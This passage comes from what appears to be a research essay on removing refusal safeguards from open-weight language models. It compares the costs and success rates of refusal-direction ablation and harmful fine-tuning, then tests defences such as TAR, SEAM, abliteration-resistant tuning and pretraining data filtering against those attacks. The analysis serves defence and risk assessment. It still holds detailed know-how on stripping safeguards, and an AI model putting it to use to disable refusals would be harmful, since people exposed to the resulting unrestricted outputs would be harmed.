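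This bottleneck may result from the way developers train models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the training signal from the first token of the refusals. Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words, and this repetition was associated with a more concentrated signal. More varied openings spread the signal over more dimensions and made refusal harder to remove. This fits the earlier evidence that the compactness of refusal depends on training, but the study covered only one small model, and the cause may differ in others.

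### What a direction adds to knowing the layer

Someone who knows which layer matters knows where to train, but still needs examples and a training run to work out how the weights should change. A direction specifies the change itself, because it determines which component to remove from each activation, and calculating that component requires no training.

Refusal ablation is a simple, precomputed change, and location mattered for this kind of change in the truthfulness experiments. It is the clearest case so far in which studying a model's internals led to a new way of removing a safeguard. Researchers can find the direction without fully understanding how the model refuses, so the evidence for cones and multiple categories gives little reason to doubt the method in models where one direction already works.

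### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so many different points in the text can determine whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each request, they generated several chains of thought and several replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain were much more consistent than replies from different chains, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

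The decision whether to refuse formed at different points in different models. On requests where the reasoning mattered most, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often settled the outcome by its first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b reached it more gradually. By contrast, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which reasoning models detected harmful intent during the chain of thought but triggered refusal only at the end.

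Removing a refusal direction made all four models answer more harmful requests, though it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On requests that all four normally refused, removing the better of two directions gave average scores between 0.56 and 0.89 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. In one model, removing the other direction scored only 0.29. The models also typically lost 5 to 30% of their original performance on harmless reasoning tests, far more than most of the older chat models lost.

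Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of activations and written reasoning in one model with 8 billion parameters. It normally refused all 100 of their test requests. They pushed its activations away from refusal and measured how many requests it then answered:

- 39% when it had to keep its original reasoning;
- 70% when it gave no reasoning;
- 94% when it wrote new reasoning during the intervention.

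When Yang and colleagues stopped the intervention but kept the new reasoning, the model still answered 48% of requests. Refusal therefore depends on both the activations and the reasoning text. They conclude that this makes reasoning models more robust to changes in activations alone. But it gives open-weight models little protection, because someone who runs a modified copy will normally let it write its own reasoning, and the intervention had a 94% success rate in that case.

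### Mixture-of-experts models and the largest models

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that subtracting one direction from the residual stream suppressed refusal in three mixture-of-experts models, even though their separate MLPs, called experts, might have broken up a single refusal signal. In gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate rose from 10% to 94% without a system prompt, and from 0% to 66% with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests. The rise was smaller in OLMoE, from 64% to 90% without a system prompt, because that model refused less to begin with.

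The refusal signal was spread unevenly across experts. The direction from a single expert achieved 78% of the full effect on average when the researchers could choose the expert from any layer, but 54% when it had to come from the layer where the full direction worked best. Earlier work had treated experts that handle harmful prompts more often than harmless ones as safety experts. In two of the three models, these experts gave no better directions than randomly chosen ones, so how often an expert handles harmful prompts is a poor guide to whether it controls refusal.

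The 94% for gpt-oss-20b is not directly comparable with the average score of 0.56 that Yamaguchi and colleagues obtained for the same model. The 94% is the share of requests answered, whereas the 0.56 also reflects how specific and convincing the answers were. The two teams also used different interventions and requests. Their results leave it uncertain how much useful help the modified model gives.

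There is hardly any direct evidence for the largest current models. The biggest model in these experiments has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024 or earlier. Researchers tested reasoning models with only 7 to 20 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Marbut and colleagues expect their results to hold for full-size mixture-of-experts models but did not test any. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, which might have richer or more redundant ways of refusing. The larger cones in bigger Qwen models are some evidence for this, but Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was still enough to control refusal in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

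## Removal costs with and without knowledge of the model's internals

Refusal ablation works on many chat models, but the fourth premise also requires it to save something that matters beside ordinary fine-tuning.

### What counts as a cost

The price of a graphics processor is only one part of the cost of removing a safeguard. A fuller account is

cost = training data + labour + (attempts × computing per attempt) + lost quality.

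Labour depends on how skilled the person is, and attempts matter because the first settings someone tries are rarely the best ones. The marginal cost saving of a new method is then

saving = cost of the cheapest existing method − cost of the new method.

Suppose someone values their time at $40 an hour. They spend two hours collecting examples and three hours on everything else, and make ten training runs at $2.50 each, for a total of $225. A method that halves the computing cost saves them $12.50, or about 6%. A method that needs no examples saves them $80, or about 36%. With costs like these, a large percentage cut in computing saves less than a modest cut in working time.

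### The price of ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove safeguards when researchers described refusal ablation. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of a Llama 2 model's refusals with 100 harmful examples, and Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version. Volkov (2024) reported the costs for Llama 3 in *Badllama 3*. The 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes on one rented processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer training methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one.

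These prices cover computing but not the work of producing the training data. Volkov reused two datasets from earlier projects, one with about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and another with about 18,000. The evidence on quality is also limited. Scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed, but Volkov judged the quality of the harmful replies only by eye.

Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of processor hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Much of this reduction came from general engineering. For example, compression shrank the weights that stay fixed during training to a quarter of their size, and a faster way of computing attention made training eight times as fast. Neither improvement required knowing which parts of a model produce refusals, and both reduced the most that a targeted method could save.

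In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a more recent and more careful baseline. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they tried 40 settings, discarded those that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by more than 10%, and reported the most harmful remaining result. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, LoRA training on harmful examples averaged 0.81. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

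When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on how much ability a model could lose and maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced one Qwen3 model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Larger models were no harder to change. In a smaller set of experiments, LoRA training on 64 examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

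Fine-tuning a much larger model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took less than $500 of computing in an evaluation from April 2026. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* attributes the evaluation to researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a news digest, the fine-tuning took about ten hours of work and lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 5%, while the model kept its core abilities. At $50 an hour, the labour would have added about $500.

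### The price of refusal ablation

Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of refusal ablation at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Volkov's limit for fine-tuning a model of the same size is half that, $2.50. Both figures are upper limits, so either method could be the cheaper one, but their costs differ by less than $5.

Volkov expects ablation to need the least compute of the methods in *Badllama 3*, because it only runs the model forward, without training it. This is plausible, but ablation also requires calculating several candidate directions and testing which one works.

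A made-up example shows how this could use up the saving. With LoRA, the backward pass costs about as much as the forward pass, so showing a model 100 examples three times costs about as much as 600 forward passes. Suppose that ablation averages the activations for 200 requests and then tests one direction from each of 32 layers on 50 requests. That makes

200 + 32 × 50 = 1,800 forward passes.

These passes would be shorter because they cover requests without long answers, but skipping the training does not guarantee less computation. It is more certain to save memory, because the program stores nothing for a backward pass.

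Arditi and colleagues emphasise the simplicity of their method. It needs no training run and no examples of harmful answers, only lists of requests, which are easy to find because researchers publish them to test models.

In a 2025 experiment, targeted fine-tuning, which trains only selected layers, removed refusals about as successfully as ordinary LoRA while using about 25% less time and 19% less memory. At Volkov's prices, cutting computing time by a quarter would save at most 13 cents for the smaller Llama 3 model and 63 cents for the larger one.

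### Both methods on the same models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. To find out how dangerous open-weight models become without their safeguards, they removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in several ways. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and also applied refusal ablation to the same models.

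The table gives compliance and quality results for some of the models. Compliance is the share of questions about biological weapons that a model answered instead of refusing. Quality is the rating another language model gave the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Model | Compliance: original | Compliance: fine-tuned | Compliance: ablated | Quality: original | Quality: fine-tuned | Quality: ablated |
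|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 67% | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 98% | 93% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 99% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | – | 97% | 92% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 99% | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 98% | 97% | 89% | 97% |

Ablation did better on both measures in all nine models that received both treatments. The ablated models scored 5 to 23 points higher on quality than the fine-tuned ones, and most were within two points of the original. Neither method changed the models' knowledge much. On multiple-choice questions about biology, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73% before any change, 73% after fine-tuning and 74% after ablation.

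This is the best evidence that interpretability helps in removing a safeguard, and the benefit it shows is a smaller loss of quality. Dombrowski and colleagues also say that ablation takes less compute because it requires no training, but they did not measure the difference. It cannot have been large, since the harmful fine-tuning runs ended after at most 24 weight updates.

Part of the quality gap may come from the training data. In the paper's sample answers, the assistant agrees to help and then asks the user for more details. A model that learned this habit would do badly at trivia, where the judge expects an answer. But fine-tuning on harmless data also hurt quality, so the 51 examples cannot explain the whole gap.

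Fine-tuning, like ablation, can remove safeguards without using harmful answers. Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples whose answers were all safe, many of them refusals. Compliance rose from 0% to 86%, higher than after training on the harmful examples. With only 50 safe examples, it rose to 74%. The ablated model still complied more often and wrote better answers.

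Ablation also failed on two models. In the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, the researchers found no direction that separated refusals from other replies and could be removed without disturbing harmless answers. They also could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama model. Their software could not handle a model of that size on eight processors, so they wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed copy, and ablation did not work on that copy. The obstacle may have been practical, but ordinary fine-tuning did work on this model, the largest in the comparison.

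### Comparisons from 2026

Newer results are less favourable to ablation. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, compared a form of fine-tuning that needs no harmful answers with refusal-ablated versions of the same models that other people had published. They used 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and scored each result as

overall score = attack success rate × share of original ability kept.

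A model that answers 90% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its ability scores 81%. Fine-tuned models also averaged 81%, while ablated models averaged 69%. A third method, which locates safety-related weights and deletes them, averaged 58% on the models it could handle. On this evidence, the two methods that relied on knowledge of the model's internals did worse than fine-tuning.

The comparison is not entirely fair to ablation. Russinovich and colleagues tuned their own method for each family of models but used existing ablated versions unchanged, and a better ablation might have scored higher. Several of the models also reason before they answer, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had already found that ablation damages reasoning models more than ordinary chat models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested only ordinary chat models from 2024, which may explain much of the disagreement.

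The comparison between ablation and fine-tuning also depends on the test. The ablated version of gpt-oss-20b had an attack success rate of 98% on two collections of harmful requests, compared with 86% and 87% for the fine-tuned version. On StrongREJECT, which also scores the quality of the answers, the ablated version scored 18% and the fine-tuned one 61%, so the ablated version's answers were apparently not much use.

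Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, studied a different case, in which security professionals want a model to stop refusing legitimate work. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on ten harmful requests. The original models scored 0.46 on the security tasks. Removing the refusal direction from their activations raised the score only to 0.50, whereas LoRA training on similar tasks raised it to 0.87.

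The harmful requests gave the opposite result. Across the three models, the original versions complied in three of 30 replies, the versions with the direction removed in 14, and the LoRA-trained versions in four. The sample is too small for precise conclusions, and the LoRA training used legitimate tasks, so it wasn't an attempt to remove safeguards in general. Still, the experiment illustrates a limit of ablation, which can release an ability that refusal was hiding but cannot teach the model anything. These small models originally refused only 17% of the security tasks, so most of their failures came from a lack of skill.

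### Trial and error

Published prices usually cover one successful run, but the search for good settings can cost many times as much. At Volkov's prices, the 40 attempts that Hossain and colleagues made for each attack would cost up to $20 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 30 attempts would cost up to $75 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The real cost was probably lower, because they trained the largest model on 64 examples, while Volkov used thousands.

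In practice, ablation also requires a search, so knowing a model's internals reduces the work less than it would if it revealed the right edit on the first attempt. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* gave each ablation method 100 attempts per model and tested older and newer releases from the same families on 972 harmful requests. After direction-removal methods were applied, the newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. One newer Gemma model refused more requests after the selected edit than before it.

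Another method in the same experiment adjusts selected weight matrices, instead of using directions, until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. This more elaborate form of ablation starts to resemble the training that ablation was meant to replace. It did better on some newer models and worse on others, with changes ranging from 26 points less refusal to 34 points more. Each result comes from a single run.

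The experiment did not include fine-tuning, so it cannot show which approach now takes fewer attempts. It was also limited to 100 attempts, and a longer search might achieve more. But if a method that once worked reliably now needs a long search on some new models, it has lost part of its advantage.

### Skill

The skill needed to remove safeguards is harder to measure than the other requirements. Fine-tuning is a common technique with many legitimate uses, and people who learn it for other reasons can use it to remove safeguards without learning anything new. Ablation is less common, but programs now automate it, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes the requirements as a few hundred prompts and a single processor.

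Ablating an unfamiliar model may even take more knowledge than fine-tuning it. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues published can fine-tune a new kind of model without extra set-up, but before it can ablate one, the user has to specify which parts of the model write to the residual stream. An automated program can do this step for the user only after someone has written the code for that kind of model.

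None of these experiments measured how long beginners take with each method, so the claim that ablation takes less skill is an inference from how the methods work. The claim is probably true for popular models that the automated programs already support.

### Whether the savings matter

Arditi and colleagues write that their ablation method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, and they don't believe it substantially changes the risk of releasing a model's weights. Wei and colleagues take a similar view of their method, which deletes safety weights. Researchers have an obvious reason to play down the dangers of their own work, but fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than a cup of coffee, which supports their view.

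A counterargument is that the main obstacle to removing safeguards is a lack of data and skill rather than money. Someone who can afford $2.50 for fine-tuning may not have a set of harmful answers or know how to run a training program. If ablation removes those obstacles, more people can strip safeguards, even though each of them saves almost no money.

This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Fifty or a hundred examples are enough for fine-tuning, harmless examples can also work, and the method that Russinovich and colleagues tested needs no answers. People without the skill to use either method can download a model that someone else has already modified. Volkov points out that a finished LoRA adapter can be smaller than 100 megabytes and works on anyone's copy of the same model. It therefore matters most whether a single capable person does the work, and such a person could use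 either method.

A second argument, that savings grow with the size of the model, is correct in absolute terms. A quarter of $2.50 is trivial, but a quarter of the $500 limit for Kimi K2.5 would be $125, and future models may be larger. However, someone who can't afford to remove the safeguard from a very large model couldn't afford to run it for long either. Volkov's figures imply a rent of at most about $3.30 per processor per hour. At that rate, the eight processors that Dombrowski and colleagues used would cost about $27 an hour, and $500 would pay for roughly 19 hours.

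Ablation's best-documented advantage, that it preserves more of the model's quality, may shrink as models grow. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the trivia questions by 23 points, the newer 70-billion-parameter model's by 13 and the 405-billion-parameter model's by only 5. Those three results don't establish a reliable trend, but they suggest that ablation has the least to offer for the largest models, where preserving quality would matter most. Nobody in these comparisons produced a good ablated version of a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter one.

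The argument is stronger if fine-tuning, the cheapest existing method, becomes more expensive, as it may when a developer has hardened a model against it. Ablation could then be a way around the defence, a possibility that *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests. For ordinary open-weight models, the fourth premise is only weakly true. Knowledge of the internals has saved people some effort and preserved the quality of some models' answers, but it has hardly reduced computing costs.

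The table sets out the evidence for each part of the cost.

| Part of the cost | Ordinary fine-tuning | Refusal ablation | Saving from ablation | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, 70 billion parameters | Under $2.50 (Volkov) | Under $5 (Arditi and colleagues) | At most $2.50, possibly none | Prices measured separately; saving inferred |
| Computing, Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 (Nexairi) | No price | Unknown | Fine-tuning measured |
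| Harmful training data | 51 to 100 answers, or none with some methods | No answers, only requests | Small | Requirements measured; value inferred |
| Skill | A common technique | Automated for popular models | Probably some for beginners | Inferred |
| Trial and error | 40 attempts per attack (Hossain and colleagues) | 100 attempts per method (*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*) | No clear saving | Inferred from separate experiments |
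| Lost quality, chat models from 2024 | 5 to 23 points below ablated models on trivia | Mostly within 2 points of the original | Clear (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Measured |
| Success and retained ability combined, 15 models | 81% | 69% | None; fine-tuning did better (Russinovich and colleagues) | Measured |

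## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Refusal ablation could save an attacker more effort on a model that resists fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or activations. Some developers try to increase it by making dangerous knowledge harder to reach, and others by keeping the model from learning that knowledge.

### Training against simulated attacks

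Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would produce a safer copy, while also training it to keep its ordinary abilities.

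If θ stands for the model's weights, the quantity to minimise is

λ₁ × (average of L_safety(attack(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ).

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and ability. TAR measures safety at attack(θ), the weights an attacker would end up with, whereas ordinary safety training would use L_safety(θ), which measures only the model as released. Backpropagating through every step of a simulated attack would take too much computation, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

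The choice of L_safety made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token.

The researchers tested this version of TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on questions related to biological weapons. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With a standard unlearning method, its score rose from 31.2% before the attacks to 64.9% after them. TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three versions of the experiment.

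TAR did much less to protect refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate averaged 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and TAR had lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) left TAR out of its comparison, partly because earlier studies had found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

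### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed SEAM, which lets an attacker train the model but makes the result useless. Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_ord the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. The central term is their cosine similarity:

L_trap = (g_harm · g_ord) / (|g_harm| |g_ord|).

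Minimising this term makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a training step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on ordinary examples changes by about −η(g_harm · g_ord). If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.8, a step of 0.1 raises the ordinary error by about 0.08. The attacker's training therefore damages the abilities that would make the model's harmful answers useful.

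The full objective is

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βL_trap.

L_unlearn makes harmful replies less likely at the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. L_refuse trains the model to refuse. When Wang and colleagues left out L_trap, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the self-destruction.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model stayed safe under weak attacks, and strong attacks severely damaged its general abilities. They also trained a model with SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the remaining categories. After the strongest attack, the undefended model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and the SEAM model scored 0.0%, but the SEAM model's average on general tests had fallen from 50.9% to 26.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge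 that someone could design an attack that keeps the model's abilities intact, and that they did not test very large models.

### Refusal ablation against both defences

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist an attacker who uses gradient descent, but refusal ablation does not use it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this gap in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). They applied each defence to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and measured attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests.

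| Requests | Safeguard | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
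| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% or 77% |

TAR has two entries because the paper reports two different results for what appears to be the same test. In one HarmBench result, TAR stopped nearly all of the attack's effect, and in the other, most of the effect remained.

For the results after ablation, Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful reply. This overstates how often a single edited model would give a harmful reply, but it is a fair measure of what a patient person could extract if they can tell which of the 96 replies is useful.

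TAR's better results also came with a large drop in general knowledge. On a broad knowledge test, the ordinary model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. TAR protected some models less well than others. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ablation raised the attack success rate from 5% to 76%.

### What it is worth to know the layer

The same experiment provides a rare measurement of how much it helps to know where to edit. Kuo and colleagues compared a randomly chosen edit with one chosen using validation data (requests kept separate from the final test). The table gives the results for SEAM.

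| Requests | One random edit | One chosen edit | 20 random edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 39% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 49% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 56% | 93% |

On BeaverTails and AdvBench, one chosen edit did better than 20 random ones. On HarmBench, one chosen edit was hardly better than a random one, but five chosen edits reached 90%, against 22% for five random edits. Selection there narrowed the search but did not identify the best edit. For TAR on BeaverTails, selection raised the single-edit rate only from 5% to 6%.

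These results fit the earlier finding on truthfulness that the location of a simple, precomputed change matters a great deal. They don't imply that knowing the location saves much money, because someone without that knowledge can make up for much of it by trying more edits, each of which costs little.

### Whether hardening changes the comparison

Kuo and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the internals matters more when fine-tuning is hard by comparing fine-tuning and ablation attacks on the same versions of Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning reached an attack success rate of 77% without a defence, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. Ablation reached 99%, 98% and 83%. Its lead over fine-tuning was therefore 22 percentage points without a defence, 25 with SEAM and 33 with TAR.

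This suggests that hardening makes interpretability more useful to an attacker, though only TAR changed the comparison much. The fine-tuning attack was also fairly mild, since nine tenths of its training data were harmless, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. The absolute figures also depend heavily on the test. Ablation broke TAR in 83% of cases here but in 26% on BeaverTails in the main experiment, which used a different judge.

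The 73% for SEAM is surprising, because Wang and colleagues reported a harmfulness score of only 9.5% after training their SEAM model on a mixture with twice the share of harmful examples. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues built the defence with examples from the same collection that supplied the attack, whereas Kuo and colleagues used a different collection. If so, SEAM protects mainly against the kind of data its developer expected, and an attacker may not need ablation to get around it.

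An attacker may not need interpretability either. They can prefill the model's reply, writing its first words so that it continues from an apparent agreement to help. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling raised the attack success rate from 1% to 34%, more than ablation did. On the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model, it raised the rate only from 2% to 6%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested two attacks that require no training on three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its first phase of training. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other was refusal ablation. The attacks substantially increased harmful replies. The paper recommends that developers test changes to prompts, activations and weights before releasing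 a model, because resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard on its own.

### Training against ablation

The obvious remedy is to include ablation among the simulated attacks. Kuo and colleagues call their version abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART repeatedly ablates the current model, measures how probable harmful replies have become, and changes the original weights to make those replies less probable after ablation. A second term preserves ordinary refusal.

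ART helped, but ablation still worked in about half of cases or more. The table gives the attack success rates on the small Gemma model.

| Safeguard | Ablation without ART | Ablation with ART |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 93% | 49% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% |

On its own, ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. On Llama 3.1, it reduced ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall protection, with attack success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. Kuo and colleagues kept the training short and present ART as a first attempt, so a more thorough version might do better.

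*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes training models to keep refusing when their refusal signal is removed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes training a model in rounds. Each round disables every refusal mechanism found so far, so the model has to develop a new one to refuse.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that plants a decoy. Harmful requests trigger an additional signal, unrelated to refusal, which the attacker mistakes for the refusal direction and removes. When attackers adapted and estimated the direction again, their success rate recovered to 65%. *Fool's Gold* itself assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and tries to make the answers the model then produces worthless.

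### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering resists tampering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used harmless expert questions about biology as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

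Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a blocklist. In one version, a trained classifier then decided whether to remove documents with at least two of these terms. A stricter version removed all such documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models lost no measurable ability outside biology.

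The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles activations.

Refusal ablation cannot expose information that a model never learned, because the model still has to compute its answer from what its weights contain. Suppose a model trained to protect privacy is asked for a seven-digit telephone number that appeared nowhere in its training text. It may refuse. Ablating its refusal direction will make it answer, but its chance of guessing the number is one in ten million. To get the right answer reliably, someone has to supply the number in the prompt or train the model on it.

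The example is simpler than most real cases, because a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related ones. O'Brien and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge by optimising changes to the activations of their filtered models. These attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on questions without answer options. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for choosing among options rather than uncovering knowledge of biology.

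### What it costs to put knowledge back

Filtering makes fine-tuning more expensive, but most people could still afford the computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. That is at least a hundred times what Volkov paid to remove refusals from a slightly larger Llama model. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of specialised biology models. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

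Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, but getting that data may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a set of research datasets and tests of this kind cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker can remove refusal with a hundred examples or none, but restoring missing expertise requires a large body of expert text, and knowing which layer to edit does not provide it.

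Developers may be able to make safeguards even harder to remove. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data, then used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on.

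*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way for developers to use localisation. Training steers knowledge of a subject into weights the developer has set aside, and the developer then deletes those weights. For biology, this removed more knowledge than data filtering did when the models' other abilities were equal. Because the developer chooses the location in advance, they don't have to find where an ordinary model stores the knowledge.

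### What filtering does not cover

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given passages containing the answers. Adding the safeguard that scrambles activations prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, so filtering protects best against misuse of information that is hard to find.

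Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that requires no rare knowledge. Writing a threatening message or a fraudulent email draws on the same skills as ordinary correspondence, and developers cannot remove those skills and keep the model useful. Refusal remains the main safeguard against these uses, and ablation can still remove it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to shape how a model responds to harmful requests during pretraining. To train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers. They added moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and marked unsafe text with a special tag. Together, these measures reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

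*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) then applied refusal ablation to versions of the model with different combinations of these measures. The version trained only on the safest text lost many of its refusals, as did the one that added only rewritten passages. Versions that also had tags or refusal dialogues lost fewer, and the version with every measure changed least. The researchers think varied training spreads safety over more of the model's activations, so removing one direction does less damage.

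This is weak evidence that safety pretraining resists ablation. Each model received only 50 harmful requests, and an ordinary Qwen3 model also kept all its refusals, so the version of ablation used may have been ineffective on some models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found SafeLM vulnerable to attacks that need no training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered versions of a model to be harmful, the filtered ones did not consistently resist better.

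O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. They suggest it did not work here because a willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text in which someone does what they are asked.

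## Whether defenders can protect the parts they have located

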